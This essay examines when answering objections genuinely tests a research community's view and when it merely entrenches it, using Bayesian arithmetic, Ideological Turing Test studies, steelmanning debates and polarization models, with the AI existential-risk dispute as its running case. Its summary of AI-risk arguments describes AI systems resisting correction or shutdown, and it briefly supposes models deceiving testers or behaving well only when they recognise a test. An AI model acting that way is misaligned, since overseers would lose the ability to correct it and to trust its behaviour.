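# When Engaging with Counterarguments Entrenches a Research Community's Views: Evidence from Psychology, Science and the AI Risk Debate

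## What it means for a critique to test a view or to reassure its holders

Research communities that hold a contested view often publish the strongest objections they can find, invite outsiders to add more, and then reply. The obvious purpose is to find errors, but people who encounter an objection together with its answer may also become more confident in what they already believed, even if the objection was poor. Psychologists have studied this effect for decades. Both the search for errors and this gain in confidence matter in the dispute over whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, where each side has spent years answering the other.

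*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a philosophy paper on that dispute, shows how hard it is to tell the two effects apart. It sets out three arguments that critics had made in the press against worrying about human extinction from AI, each as numbered premises and a conclusion, and assesses them. Six of the seven authors work in philosophy departments. The other, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for safeguards against catastrophic AI. The first argument, the Distraction Argument, holds that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harms AI does today, partly by feeding hype and investment. Swoboda and colleagues accepted that funding for generative AI had grown almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the growth, and thought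 the success of ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They added that even if the talk had raised investment, some of the money could go towards fixing present harms.

Suppose that a group worried about extinction publishes an exercise like this and its members go on believing what they believed before. Their view may have been sound and survived a serious challenge, or the challenge may have been one that could never have weakened it. The Distraction Argument concerns the effects of talking about extinction, and it could be right or wrong however likely extinction is, so refuting it gives almost no reason to think extinction more likely. Swoboda and colleagues do not suggest otherwise; they wanted to give popular arguments a careful academic hearing. The members may also have come away more confident, or less willing to listen, than the reply justified. The published text would look the same in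 all of these cases.

A critique is a published argument against a view, by an insider or an outsider. A steelman is the strongest version of an opposing argument that a writer can construct, usually one the writer rejects. A critique is a real test of a view if the view would probably have failed it had the view been false, a condition that can be stated exactly using probability theory. A critique reassures people who hold a view if it leaves them more comfortable although it had little chance of showing them wrong. Entrenchment is a rise in confidence, or in resistance to later arguments, that the exchange does not justify. Reassurance can turn into entrenchment, but entrenchment can also follow a real test if people gain more confidence from the view's survival than the test justifies.

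### Belief, certainty and resistance

"Confidence" has several parts, and studies of persuasion measure different ones. One part is credence, the probability a person gives to a claim. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30%, reads a critique and a rebuttal, and still says 30%. A survey that measured only her credence would find no effect.

Her 30% may also have gone from a loose guess to a settled judgement. Psychologists use the term "attitude certainty" for how sure people are that their view is correct. It differs from a high credence, since a person can be quite certain that a coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. She may also have become more resistant to the next argument, so an objection that would have lowered her estimate to 20% last month might now lower it only to 28%.

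None of these movements is a fault in itself. Someone who has watched a strong objection fail has reason to be more certain and to spend less time on that objection if it is raised again. An unchanged credence doesn't show bias either, because a person who was already right should often keep the same credence. The fault lies in becoming more certain than the exchange warrants, or more resistant to arguments that the exchange didn't address.

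### The Ideological Turing Test

An answer to the other side counts for little if the community misunderstands the other side's view. In an Econlib post (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan proposed a way to check for this misunderstanding. In his Ideological Turing Test, a person tries to pass for someone who holds the opposing view by stating it as clearly and persuasively as its holders do, much as a computer in Alan Turing's original test tries to pass for a human in conversation. Caplan was replying to Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain conservative positions but conservatives cannot explain liberal ones. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to take the test himself by joining five liberals with social science doctorates in a chat room. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who was the impostor. Krugman would then try to pass as a libertarian before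 libertarian readers in the same way.

Caplan also inferred that a position is less likely to be correct if people can explain it correctly and still disagree with it. He called the criterion imperfect. A problem arises when each side can explain the other's position and still disagrees, because the criterion then counts against both.

Both sides sometimes pass. In Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, 902 Americans wrote at least 100 words on why they were Democrats or Republicans, and half of them were pretending. Another 746 partisans tried, for money, to pick out the fakes and did no better than chance. A statistical model was about 70% accurate, so the fakes differed from the real statements in ways that readers missed. The readers could not ask questions, which makes this an easier test to pass than Caplan's chat room. However,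 research that Experimental History cites found that people did badly at imitating their opponents on Obamacare.

*The Ideological Turing Test* (Brand, Brady and Stafford, 2025) used a different pass mark. The researchers asked 600 people in Britain for three reasons on each side of the debate over Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines or veganism. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they agreed, on average, with their own side's arguments. About 54% of imitations passed on vaccines, 65% on Brexit and 71% on veganism. The researchers removed sarcasm and insults before the arguments were rated, which must have helped some of the imitators. People who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass, and on one measure for veganism they were less likely to. Long exposure to a dispute is therefore weak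 evidence that a researcher understands the other side.

Published steelmen also differ from the test because readers know who wrote them. When the legal scholar Ilya Somin tried to argue as a liberal on his blog, more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011), he said this was partly because his readers already knew he was a libertarian and were wary.

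Arguing the other side's case can also change the person who argues it. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, had 203 students defend either their own position or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. The students earned more if judges thought their argument was both better and sincere. Students who argued for the opposite side moved towards it by 0.91 of a standard deviation if they wrote their case and by 0.51 if they debated in an online chat, and part of the shift remained two to six weeks later. This counts against the idea that stating an opponent's case can only harden the writer. But the exercise does not test which view is right, because students on both sides of an issue moved towards the other side, and they cannot all have been moving towards the right answer. The judges' rating of an argument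 also made no difference to how far the student moved.

### The dispute over steelmanning

The advice to strengthen an opponent's argument before answering it is old, and many people treat it as good manners. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's version, which Brand and colleagues quote, is to restate a position so well that its holder says, "Thanks, I wish I'd thought of putting it that way". The important part is the holder's approval, which a steelman does not require.

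That gap is the main complaint in Rob Bensinger's *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), a post on LessWrong, a forum where many people worried about AI write. Bensinger argues that steelmanning replaces the factual question of what another person believes with the question of which nearby belief the writer would find more plausible. He thinks this makes it harder to understand opponents and to notice one's own mistakes about them. He would rather people try to pass each other's Ideological Turing Tests and look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view on the main dispute. He quotes two well-known writers on AI risk whose arguments others had steelmanned. Holden Karnofsky wrote that steelmen of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views", and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that steelmanning usually produces something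 weaker than the original.

A commenter on a reply to Bensinger explains how trying to improve someone's argument can produce a weaker one. In the commenter's example, someone holds a position for five reasons. She leaves out the first because it seems obvious to her, and the last two because they would take too long to explain. Her reader sees the other two, slightly misunderstands both, and improves them as he understands them. His versions may still be worse than hers because he never learned what made hers strong.

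The reply, Zack M. Davis's *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* (2024), has a different aim, which is to learn about the world. Other people's beliefs interest Davis mainly as a means to that. When someone makes a flawed criticism of his ideas, he wants to repair it, because the repaired version may expose a real weakness that a quick rebuttal would miss. Programmers routinely do this when they accept a colleague's suggestion with changes. Davis argues that requiring critics to pass his Ideological Turing Test first would only make it harder for them to point out his errors. He concedes that some people make an argument worse when they think they are strengthening it, and that the test is the right remedy in those cases.

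A comment on Bensinger's post applies reasoning like Davis's to AI. People who find the first arguments for AI risk convincing tend to keep studying them, while people who find them silly stop. The best-read participants are then disproportionately believers, and a sceptic's objection may look weak only because the sceptic stopped reading early. Strengthening that objection could reveal something the well-read have missed.

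Davis is right that a repaired objection can be a better test than the original, but how good a test it is depends largely on who repairs it. A writer who rejects the objection's conclusion decides which repairs are plausible and when to stop. The discussion around *In favor of steelmanning* (2023) includes a technique of fixing a flaw in an argument, refuting the argument anyway, and then fixing the next flaw, until the argument seems beyond repair. The writer's view has passed a demanding test only if those were the best repairs available. Otherwise the exercise shows little about the view, and readers who do not know the opponents' work cannot tell the difference. Charitable reading carries a similar risk. The Volokh Conspiracy gives the case of a reader who charitably assumes that a judge's odd argument rests on a deeper political philosophy, and then dismisses the argument because he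 rejects the philosophy.

Strengthening an argument can also be unfair to third parties. The philosophers Scott Aikin and John Casey call this the "iron man" fallacy in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014). In their example, the congressman Eric Cantor denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes, and an interviewer corrected him. A blogger then defended Cantor by pointing out that taxes had fallen overall under Reagan. This claim was easier to defend, but Cantor had not made it, and it made an accurate interviewer look careless.

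Swoboda and colleagues wrote openly that they were "less concerned with exegetic accuracy", and they did not attribute the reconstructed arguments to anyone in particular. That is reasonable when the sources are scattered remarks in interviews. But any critic can answer that she never argued that way, and the exchange then resolves little of the disagreement between her and the people who worry about AI.

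### The two camps on AI

People worried about AI think that advanced systems have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Swoboda and colleagues give the main argument in steps. It is very hard to specify exactly what we want a system to do, so a powerful system may end up pursuing something else. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, keeps that goal and gains resources, so it will tend to seek those things. If it can improve itself, it might overtake human abilities quickly. When people notice the problem and try to correct the system or switch it off, it will have reason to resist, and it will probably win if it is far more capable than they are. A separate worry is that malicious people could use AI to make biological or chemical weapons, even if the AI has no such goals itself. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong,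 2026) sets out the reasoning of the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who goes further. He thinks permanent control is impossible because it would require software that stays free of bugs for a century or more, even as it modifies itself.

AI optimists think the chance of catastrophe is small or that people can manage it, but they do not think extinction would matter any less. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects very capable systems to arrive gradually, which would leave time to find and fix faults. He argues that new technologies have always prompted countermeasures, and that a personal AI assistant could screen out manipulative messages much as a spam filter does. He also argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the industry, so no single actor is likely to keep a decisive lead. Other optimists argue that AI will lack the drives that would lead it to harm people,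 because engineers design AI systems, whereas evolution shaped animals. Several have also said that there is no credible near-term path to superintelligence. Progress in AI could disprove that claim without refuting the optimists' other arguments.

Koçak and colleagues used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI between 2018 and March 2026, and compared thousands of pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. They looked for root disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. Causal claims made up 40% of these roots, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%, although 39% of the premises the speakers relied on were factual. The exact percentages deserve some caution because podcast guests are an unusual sample and language models did the sorting. The general pattern fits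 the arguments above, in which LeCun and Yampolskiy mostly disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

Few observations can settle questions like these soon, because the forecasts concern systems that nobody has built yet. Both camps expect years without catastrophe while systems remain too weak to cause one, so such years favour neither side by much, and a catastrophe would settle the matter too late to be useful. Many smaller events are consistent with both views. If a company catches its model deceiving testers and retrains it, both sides can claim support, since the worried predicted the deception and the optimists predicted that it would be corrected. Evidence on some of the forecasts is accumulating, especially on how fast capabilities grow, and experiments can reduce uncertainty about some of the causal questions. Meanwhile,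 people rely heavily on argument and on their impression of how well each side has answered the other.

### Evidence for and against reassurance

The clearest evidence of reassurance would come from varying the quality of the objections and answers. If people are equally reassured by a weak objection and a serious one, or by a bad answer and a good one, their reassurance does not depend on how well the view was defended. Greater resistance to objections that nobody had yet answered would also suggest reassurance. Published exchanges offer weaker signs, such as that the holders of the view chose which objections to answer, that opponents do not recognise the case the reply attributes to them, or that nobody said in advance what would count as losing the argument.

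Other findings would count against reassurance. Opponents might accept the steelman as their own view. The two sides might agree beforehand on what each possible result would mean, and then stick to it. Certainty might fall after a poor reply as readily as it rises after a good one. A community might also keep its main conclusion but drop an argument it used to rely on, or change its research plans, which would suggest that the criticism influenced its thinking. These standards apply equally to optimists and the worried when they answer each other. Applying them usually requires measuring credence, certainty and resistance before and after the exchange, and such measurements seldom accompany published debates.

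## When answering an objection is evidence, and when it is not

A survey taken before and after an exchange measures how much people changed their views, but not how much they should have. According to probability theory, that depends on three numbers: the group's credence in its view before the exchange, the probability that it would answer the objection if the view were true, and the probability that it would answer the objection if the view were false.

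### What an answer is worth

Suppose a group holds its view with a credence of 70%, and a critic publishes an objection. If the view is true, the group will find a satisfactory answer with probability 0.95. Its members are resourceful and the objection leaves them plenty of room, so they would find one with probability 0.90 even if the view were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the group's credence after it succeeds:

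(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.665 ÷ 0.935 ≈ 71%

The 0.665 is the chance that the view is true and the group answers the objection. The 0.935 is the overall chance that the group answers it. Answering the objection therefore raises the probability that the view is true by about one percentage point. If the group had failed to answer, that probability would have fallen to about 54%, by the same calculation with 0.05 and 0.10 in place of 0.95 and 0.90.

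Now suppose a mistaken group would struggle to answer the objection. The group has a 90% chance of answering it if its view is true and a 30% chance if its view is false. Answering it raises the group's confidence in its view from 70% to 87.5%, and failing to answer it lowers that confidence to 25%.

The two answers differ in their likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the answer if the view is true divided by its probability if the view is false. Multiplying the odds that the view is true by this ratio gives the new odds. A credence of 70% is odds of 7 to 3. The answer to the harder objection has a ratio of 3, so it raises the odds to 21 to 3, or 87.5%. The answer to the easier one has a ratio of about 1.06, so even if it is correct and complete, it gives the view almost no support.

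We can only estimate these probabilities, and the hardest is the probability that a group would answer objections to its own satisfaction even if its view were wrong. In the dispute over AI risk, optimists and those who are worried have each published answers to many of the other side's objections, and each camp finds most of its own answers satisfactory. Since the two camps cannot both be right about the size of the danger, at least one has done this while holding a mistaken view, which suggests that the probability is high.

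Many groups will publish some reply to any prominent critique, whether or not they can answer it, so the existence of a reply has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and is therefore weak evidence. Eliezer Yudkowsky similarly argues in *The Bottom Line* that if someone's real rule is never to pay for an expensive repair, the reasons he writes down afterwards have no bearing on whether the repair was needed. Yudkowsky adds that this doesn't justify dismissing an opponent as a clever arguer, since a clever arguer may still say something true.

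How convincing the reply sounds may be no better a guide. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2019, the blogger Scott Alexander describes refusing to change his mind about ancient history however good an amateur's argument seems. He reasons that if false arguments in a field sound as convincing to him as true ones, then sounding convincing is no evidence that an argument is true. This reasoning is valid, but a community that uses it to ignore its critics must also stop treating how convincing its own replies sound as evidence that they are right.

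The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo calls a real test "severe". Severity matters, but a test can be hard to pass without being informative. Some critics are almost impossible to satisfy. If a group would satisfy such a critic with probability 0.10 when its view is right and 0.08 when it is wrong, failing to do so should lower its confidence in that view only from 70% to about 69.5%. It is therefore reasonable for a community to carry on after failing to persuade such a critic.

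### Why nobody can expect a critique to strengthen a view

Before the group replies to the easier objection, it has a 93.5% chance of success, which would take it to 71.1%, and a 6.5% chance of failure, which would take it to 53.8%. Weighted by those chances, the average is exactly 70%. For the harder objection, a 72% chance of reaching 87.5% and a 28% chance of falling to 25% also average 70%. In general, for a view H and a possible success E:

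P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

Yudkowsky named this result in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. A group can expect to probably answer a critique and raise its credence as a result. But it must also expect its credence to fall if it fails, and the more likely the rise, the larger the possible fall must be relative to it. If the group expects the critique to raise its credence on average, it either has made a mistake or should already hold the higher credence.

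Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee von Langenfeld, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described their trials in 1631. Both an evil life and a good life counted as proof of a woman's guilt, because witches were thought to pretend to be virtuous. So did both fear and calm in prison. If a good life had been evidence of witchcraft, an evil life would have been evidence against it.

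Both camps on AI can make this mistake. A worried researcher may treat a model's misbehaviour in tests as a sign of danger and its good behaviour as a sign that it is hiding something. An optimist may treat both good behaviour and misbehaviour that a company corrects as signs of safety. Each inference can be reasonable by itself, and good behaviour may be very weak evidence of safety if the model can recognise a test. But good behaviour and misbehaviour cannot both raise the same person's confidence in the same claim.

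An unbiased group can also have a record of rising confidence. If the view is true, the harder objection will raise the group's credence to 81% on average, because the group will usually answer it successfully. Someone who already knew the view was true would expect that rise, but the group can't expect it without assuming the view is true, which is the point in dispute.

Criticism can still improve a group's decisions. In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms discusses a theorem of decision theory which says that the expected value of deciding after getting new information, judged in advance, is at least as high as that of deciding without it. The gain comes from results that would change the decision. Suppose the group should drop its research programme if its credence falls below 50%. The easier objection would leave its credence at 71% or 54%, so the group would continue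 either way, and trying to answer the objection could not have improved its decision. The harder objection could lower its credence to 25%, and the group would then stop.

### Ten answered critiques

A group that has answered ten critiques may feel that its view has survived ten tests. The table gives the group's credence in that view under different assumptions, starting from 70%.

| What happened | Easier objections (0.95 if right, 0.90 if wrong) | Harder objections (0.90 if right, 0.30 if wrong) |
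|---|---|---|
| Answered one | 71% | 87.5% |
| Failed to answer one | 54% | 25% |
| Answered ten independent objections | 80% | 99.999% |
| Answered ten versions of one objection | 71% | 87.5% |

Answering ten easy objections is some evidence that a group is right, because a mistaken group would answer all ten only 35% of the time, compared with 60% for a group that is right. But a group that treats each easy objection as a severe test will become almost certain when the evidence supports only 80% confidence.

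The bottom row assumes that a group able to answer one version of an objection can answer the rest in the same way, whether or not its view is true. Critics of the worried camp have argued that machines will have no wish to survive, that only evolution produces a drive to dominate, and that engineers will choose what AI systems want. The worried camp answers all three largely with one argument, that almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running, and if that argument is wrong, it is wrong in all three cases. Optimists likewise answer warnings about deception, software bugs and loss of control with one reply, that engineers will find and fix faults as systems improve. Real objections usually overlap only partly, so the right figure lies somewhere between the bottom two rows. Where it lies depends on how many of the replies would fail together, which can't be learned by counting them.

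A perfect record is also a reason to doubt that the objections were hard. Even a group that is right would answer all ten hard objections only 35% of the time. Suppose an onlooker initially thinks it equally likely that all ten objections were hard or that all ten were easy. After ten successes, she should be 68% confident that they were easy and 86% confident that the group's view is right. A research community that has never had to concede an objection should therefore ask who chose the objections and who decided that the answers were good enough.

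### Weak arguments from opponents and from one's own side

Sometimes the critique itself is poor, and a weak argument for a claim can lower belief in it. Brown University (2011) described experiments by Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman that found this effect. Some participants read that the US Senate had passed a bill offering a $250 tax credit for hybrid cars, then judged how likely it was that a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. They gave lower estimates than people who had not read about the credit, although others who saw only the sentence about the credit rated it as evidence for the claim.

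The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Participants could take $10 for certain or gamble on receiving $30 if a prediction came true. One prediction was that Republicans would win the House of Representatives in 2010, and the weak evidence for it was that the Denver Post had endorsed a Republican in a close race in Colorado (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013). People who saw weak evidence of this kind were less willing to gamble.

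The researchers explained this as an error. People focus on the cause they are given and forget others that could produce the same result, whereas people given no evidence think of better reasons themselves. If that is the whole explanation, a critic's weak argument may make readers more confident in the view she attacks without giving them a good reason to be.

But a weak argument can be evidence against its own conclusion. In *Damned by Faint Praise* (2009), Adam Harris, Adam Corner and Ulrike Hahn asked 95 students to rate whether a university should accept an applicant called James to study mathematics. Some then read a reference describing James as punctual and smartly dressed. The reference lowered their ratings when it came from his mathematics teacher, but had no reliable effect when it came from a tutor who met him once a term. The remark about punctuality raised ratings when the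 teacher had first praised James's mathematical ability.

The students drew a conclusion from what the teacher left out. A teacher who knows James's work and wants to help him would mention his mathematical ability if he had any. The omission counts against James if it is less likely when he is good at mathematics than when he is not. Almost all the students who read only the weak reference gave probabilities that met this condition, and ratings did not fall among the other four. The later paper *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) presents this inference as a general framework that specifies when weak praise should backfire.

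*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested the role of the speaker in a game. Two contestants could see five sticks, each between one and nine inches long, but a judge could not. One contestant wanted the judge to decide that the average length was above five inches, and the other wanted the opposite. Each could reveal one stick. If the first contestant reveals a six-inch stick, a judge who takes it at face value should lean slightly towards an average above five. But if that contestant would have chosen the longest stick, the other four are no longer than six inches, and the average is probably below five.

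The researchers asked 723 people which stick they expected a contestant to show, and then had them act as the judge. About two-thirds expected the strongest evidence. After seeing a weak stick, these people's belief in the contestant's side averaged 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral, while the others' averaged 50.1. The researchers measured expectations rather than manipulating them, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the result suggests that the people who turned against a weak argument were often reasoning about its source, and turned against it only when they thought the source had nothing better.

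These conditions explain why a weak critique from an opponent is stronger evidence for a group's view than a weak steelman written by one of its members. Suppose a capable opponent has studied the question, wants to win, and has had time to prepare. She might offer a weak case with probability 0.20 if her view is right and 0.60 if it is wrong. Her weak case has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the group's view and raises the group's credence in that view from 70% to 87.5%. A group member who writes a steelman of her position knows less about it and has less reason to keep trying. He might produce a weak one with probability 0.70 if her view is right and 0.75 if it is wrong, so a weak steelman raises the group's credence from 70% to only about 71%.

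Many public criticisms fall somewhere between these cases. The press remarks that Swoboda and colleagues assessed were probably not the best cases the critics could make, and some able sceptics stop studying the subject before they have made one. Barnett and colleagues raise the possibility that speakers with hidden motives hold back their most extreme arguments to seem reasonable. The group may also have chosen which critics to answer. Sloman suggested that one way to undermine an opposing position is to emphasise its weakest argument. If a community does this, its success in answering that argument mostly reflects its own selection and is very little evidence about the opposing position.

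The same inference applies to replies. If a group has the expertise, time and strong motivation to defend its view, but its best answer to a serious objection is still poor, that is evidence against the view. The group's members have reason to notice this even if no critic does.

### Using the same support twice

In *One Argument Against An Army*, Yudkowsky, who is among the people most worried about AI, describes another way to gain confidence from objections. The imaginary country of Freedonia suspects its neighbour Sylvania of causing meteor strikes on its cities. It has three reasons: the strikes fell near the border, there was odd trading on Sylvania's stock market beforehand, and the Sylvanian ambassador muttered about "heavenly vengeance". Someone objects that Sylvania profits from trade with Freedonia. A Freedonian repeats the three reasons, finds that they outweigh the one objection,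 and keeps her belief. Someone else points out that Sylvania has no space programme. She repeats the same three reasons and finds that they outweigh this one objection too. After answering many objections this way, she is surer than ever.

She should have become less sure each time. Her original credence already reflected her three reasons, so each objection was the only new evidence and should have lowered it, perhaps only slightly. Suppose she began at 70%, and each objection was slightly more likely if Sylvania was innocent than if it was guilty, with a likelihood ratio of 0.8. The first objection should have lowered her credence to 65%. Ten equally strong, independent objections should have lowered it to 20%, although no single one came close to outweighing her original case.

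This error is easy to miss in published debates because each reply can be reasonable on its own. An author worried about AI risk may respond to the point that current systems behave safely by repeating the general argument that powerful systems will seek resources. An optimist may respond to an experiment in which a model deceived its testers by repeating that earlier technologies became safer with use. Either may be right that the evidence as a whole still favours their original view. But a reply answers an objection only if it weakens the objection itself, for example by showing a flaw in the experiment. Otherwise the author should become slightly less confident and keep that lower confidence in the next exchange.

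### Warnings about objections to come

Sometimes a community deals with an objection before its members have heard it. Philosopher Endre Begby's *Evidential Preemption* (2021) discusses speakers who make a claim and warn listeners that they will meet apparent evidence against it. The warning implies that this evidence is misleading, or that the speaker has already taken it into account. Begby argues that a listener who is justified in trusting the claim is also justified in trusting the speaker's assessment of the evidence, so she may be entitled to keep her belief with little change when she later meets the objection. He thinks such warnings can be used to manipulate people, but can also help someone who cannot work through a complicated body of evidence alone. Psychologists have studied a related technique, inoculation, in experiments.

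In *Against Evidential Preemption* (2024), Tim Butzer disputes the central claim. He argues that when a speaker warns that others will disagree, the warning is evidence that they do, and the listener should take account of it at once. Suppose a trusted expert's claim would by itself leave a listener 90% confident, and learning that another informed person disagrees should bring her down to 82%. If the expert mentions the disagreement, she should be at 82% when he finishes speaking. She can then stay there when she meets the dissenter, because she has already counted his dissent. Staying at 90% throughout would be a mistake.

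Begby's case is strongest when the listener has good reason to trust the first speaker and knows nothing about the second. Butzer accepts that the second speaker's dissent may then count for little, but attributes this to the listener's existing trust, which would have led her to discount a stranger's dissent even without a warning. He also accepts that a warning can make a speaker seem better informed, but says that merely knowing about a disagreement does not make anyone an expert. Another philosopher, Thomas Kelly, objected that preemption would let chance decide what people should believe. If two equally good experts are each ready to warn against the other, and a coin toss decides which one the listener meets first, the toss should not also decide which one she believes. Butzer reports that Begby agreed about the coin toss but held that preemption can still work where the background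 is different. Butzer ends his paper by telling readers that any defence Begby offers will fail.

Butzer's argument seems right for objections that the warning describes in full. In research, however, later objections often contain more than the warning did. A newcomer to AI safety may hear that sceptics will point to the good behaviour of current systems, and a newcomer to an AI company may hear that pessimists will point to alarming laboratory demonstrations. Neither warning can include the results of experiments run later. If a newcomer dismisses those results because she was expecting "that kind of objection", she discounts evidence that neither she nor the person who warned her had seen when the warning was given.

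### Can a community that does not move be rational?

Under ordinary Bayesian reasoning, a community should change its views very little after hearing easy objections. It is harder to justify a community keeping its views, or growing more confident in them, when serious evidence arrives on both sides, but several philosophers and psychologists have argued that this can also be rational.

Kelly's earlier paper, *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), starts from experiments in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same mixed evidence and moved further apart. He first considers a dogmatist, who reasons that since her belief is true, any evidence against it must be misleading and she can ignore it. Kelly rejects this reasoning because it would make her final belief depend on which evidence she happened to see first, and because seeing the contrary evidence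 may remove her justification for calling it misleading.

However, participants in such experiments seem to examine contrary evidence more closely than evidence they like, and so they find more of its flaws. Kelly later described the 2008 paper as exploring the hypothesis that this process is rational, given the psychology available at the time. There is a good case for that hypothesis, because a real flaw weakens an argument no matter why someone looked for it.

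The problem lies in the arguments she examined less closely. Suppose that half the arguments on each side are flawed, that a thorough search finds 90% of flaws and a quick look finds 30%, and that neither produces false alarms. An argument then has a 9% chance of being flawed if it survives a thorough search, and a 41% chance if it survives only a quick look. Someone who checks her opponents' arguments thoroughly and her own side's quickly should therefore trust the surviving arguments on her own side less than those on the other. The defence justifies a community in rejecting bad objections, but not in forgetting how little it has checked its own case.

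A second defence appeals to background beliefs. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, showed that two people with opposing views can each become more confident in their own view after the same observation without breaking the rules of probability. In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, they found that this was relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered, though we cannot infer from this how common it is among people.

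An AI company's report of a year without serious incidents could move two people's views further apart. Ann gives a 30% chance that the company's systems are dangerous and thinks it reports honestly. She expects a clean report with probability 0.8 if the systems are safe and 0.4 if they are dangerous, so the report lowers her estimate to 18%. Ben starts at 70% and thinks the company would hide trouble if its systems were dangerous but openly report minor failures if they were safe. He expects a clean report with probability 0.6 if the systems are safe and 0.9 if they are dangerous, so the same report raises his estimate to 78%.

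Both have reasoned correctly from what they believed about the company. But if the company does report an incident, those same beliefs require Ann to raise her estimate to 56% and Ben to lower his to 37%. If Ben would have treated the incident as further evidence of danger, he is reasoning the way people did in the witch trials, and the defence does not apply to him. The disagreement also suggests investigating whether companies hide incidents. A community can use this defence for a while, but the defence weakens the longer the community leaves such a question unexamined when it could have found the answer.

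Distrust between groups of researchers can have a similar result. In *Scientific Polarization* (2018), the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall modelled scientists choosing between an old option and a new, slightly better one. Scientists who think the new option is better try it and share their results. Everyone updates on these results, but treats them as less certain the further the source's beliefs are from their own. If distrust grows quickly enough with this distance, the community can split permanently, with some scientists settling on the better option while others stop learning from them and keep the worse one. *Polarization and Disagreement*, an explanatory blog post, notes that people can also polarize when they disagree only about how reliable their sources are.

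Scientists in this model have a reason for caution, because someone who seems badly mistaken about a question may also be a poor source of evidence on it. But they judge reliability by disagreement, so they give the least weight to the people whose results could correct a mistake. This caution is poorly justified when a critic's disagreement is the only sign that she is unreliable, and better justified when the community has independent grounds for distrust, such as a record of failed replications. One side of the model's split community is wrong, so stable disagreement does not mean that the evidence is balanced.

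Kevin Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) addresses a problem that the other defences leave open, which is that people can often predict which way their own opinions will move. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. He had no opinion on whether philosophers can sharply separate statements true by definition from statements true because of facts about the world. Most Oxford students thought so and most Harvard students did not, so he could predict his future view from his choice of university, even though that choice was not evidence about the question. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, conservation of expected evidence means that people cannot expect their opinions to move in a particular direction, even when they have different background beliefs or trust different sources. Ann and Ben, for example, could not have predicted which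 way the report would move them.

Dorst answers that some evidence is ambiguous. His example is judging whether a string of letters with gaps can be completed to make a word. Someone who finds a word knows the string has a solution, but someone who finds none cannot tell whether there is no word or she missed it. Suppose that half of such strings have a solution and that she finds half of those. Her credence that a string has a solution starts at 50% and rises to 100% on the quarter of strings she solves. If she knew exactly how good she was, it should fall to 33% on the rest, which would keep her average at 50%. Dorst argues that because she is unsure what her failure means, she can rationally stay near 50%. If she stays at 47%, her average over many strings will be 60%, and she will become confident that more than half have solutions. She could have predicted this shift, even though each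 search could be expected to make her more accurate.

Arguments can work in the same way. If a community's background beliefs make flaws easier to recognise in objections than in its own arguments, it gets clear results when it examines objections but ambiguous ones when it examines its own arguments. Dorst argues that this can make some confirmation bias rational, but he accepts that steps towards the truth can add up to a predictable drift away from it.

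This excuse is strongest for an individual reading alone, who may have no way of telling what she has missed. A research community can find out by giving its own arguments to people who reject them, and by planting known errors in arguments on both sides and counting how many its members catch. If they catch 80% of the errors in objections and 40% of those in their own arguments, they know roughly how much less reassured they should be when they find no errors in their own case. Ambiguity that the community could have reduced with little effort years ago is a much weaker excuse for its confidence today.

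## Experiments on two-sided messages and inoculation

Early in 1945, the US Army feared that its soldiers expected Japan to surrender soon after Germany. Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield, psychologists who evaluated the Army's films and broadcasts, tested two radio talks arguing that the war in the Pacific would last at least two more years. One gave only reasons to expect a long war, and the other also mentioned reasons to expect a short one. The talks were otherwise identical, according to an account from the Social Science Research Council. The researchers compared the talks' effects on men with different initial opinions and levels of ability.

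*Experiments on Mass Communication* (1949) reported that both talks made soldiers expect a longer war and that neither worked better overall. The two-sided talk worked better on men who had expected a short war and on the better educated, while the one-sided talk worked better on men who already expected a long war. Both talks moved soldiers away from the truth, since Japan surrendered about three months after Germany. A research community that publishes objections and replies for its own members mostly addresses people who already agree, and the experiment gives no reason to think that mentioning the other side persuades them further.

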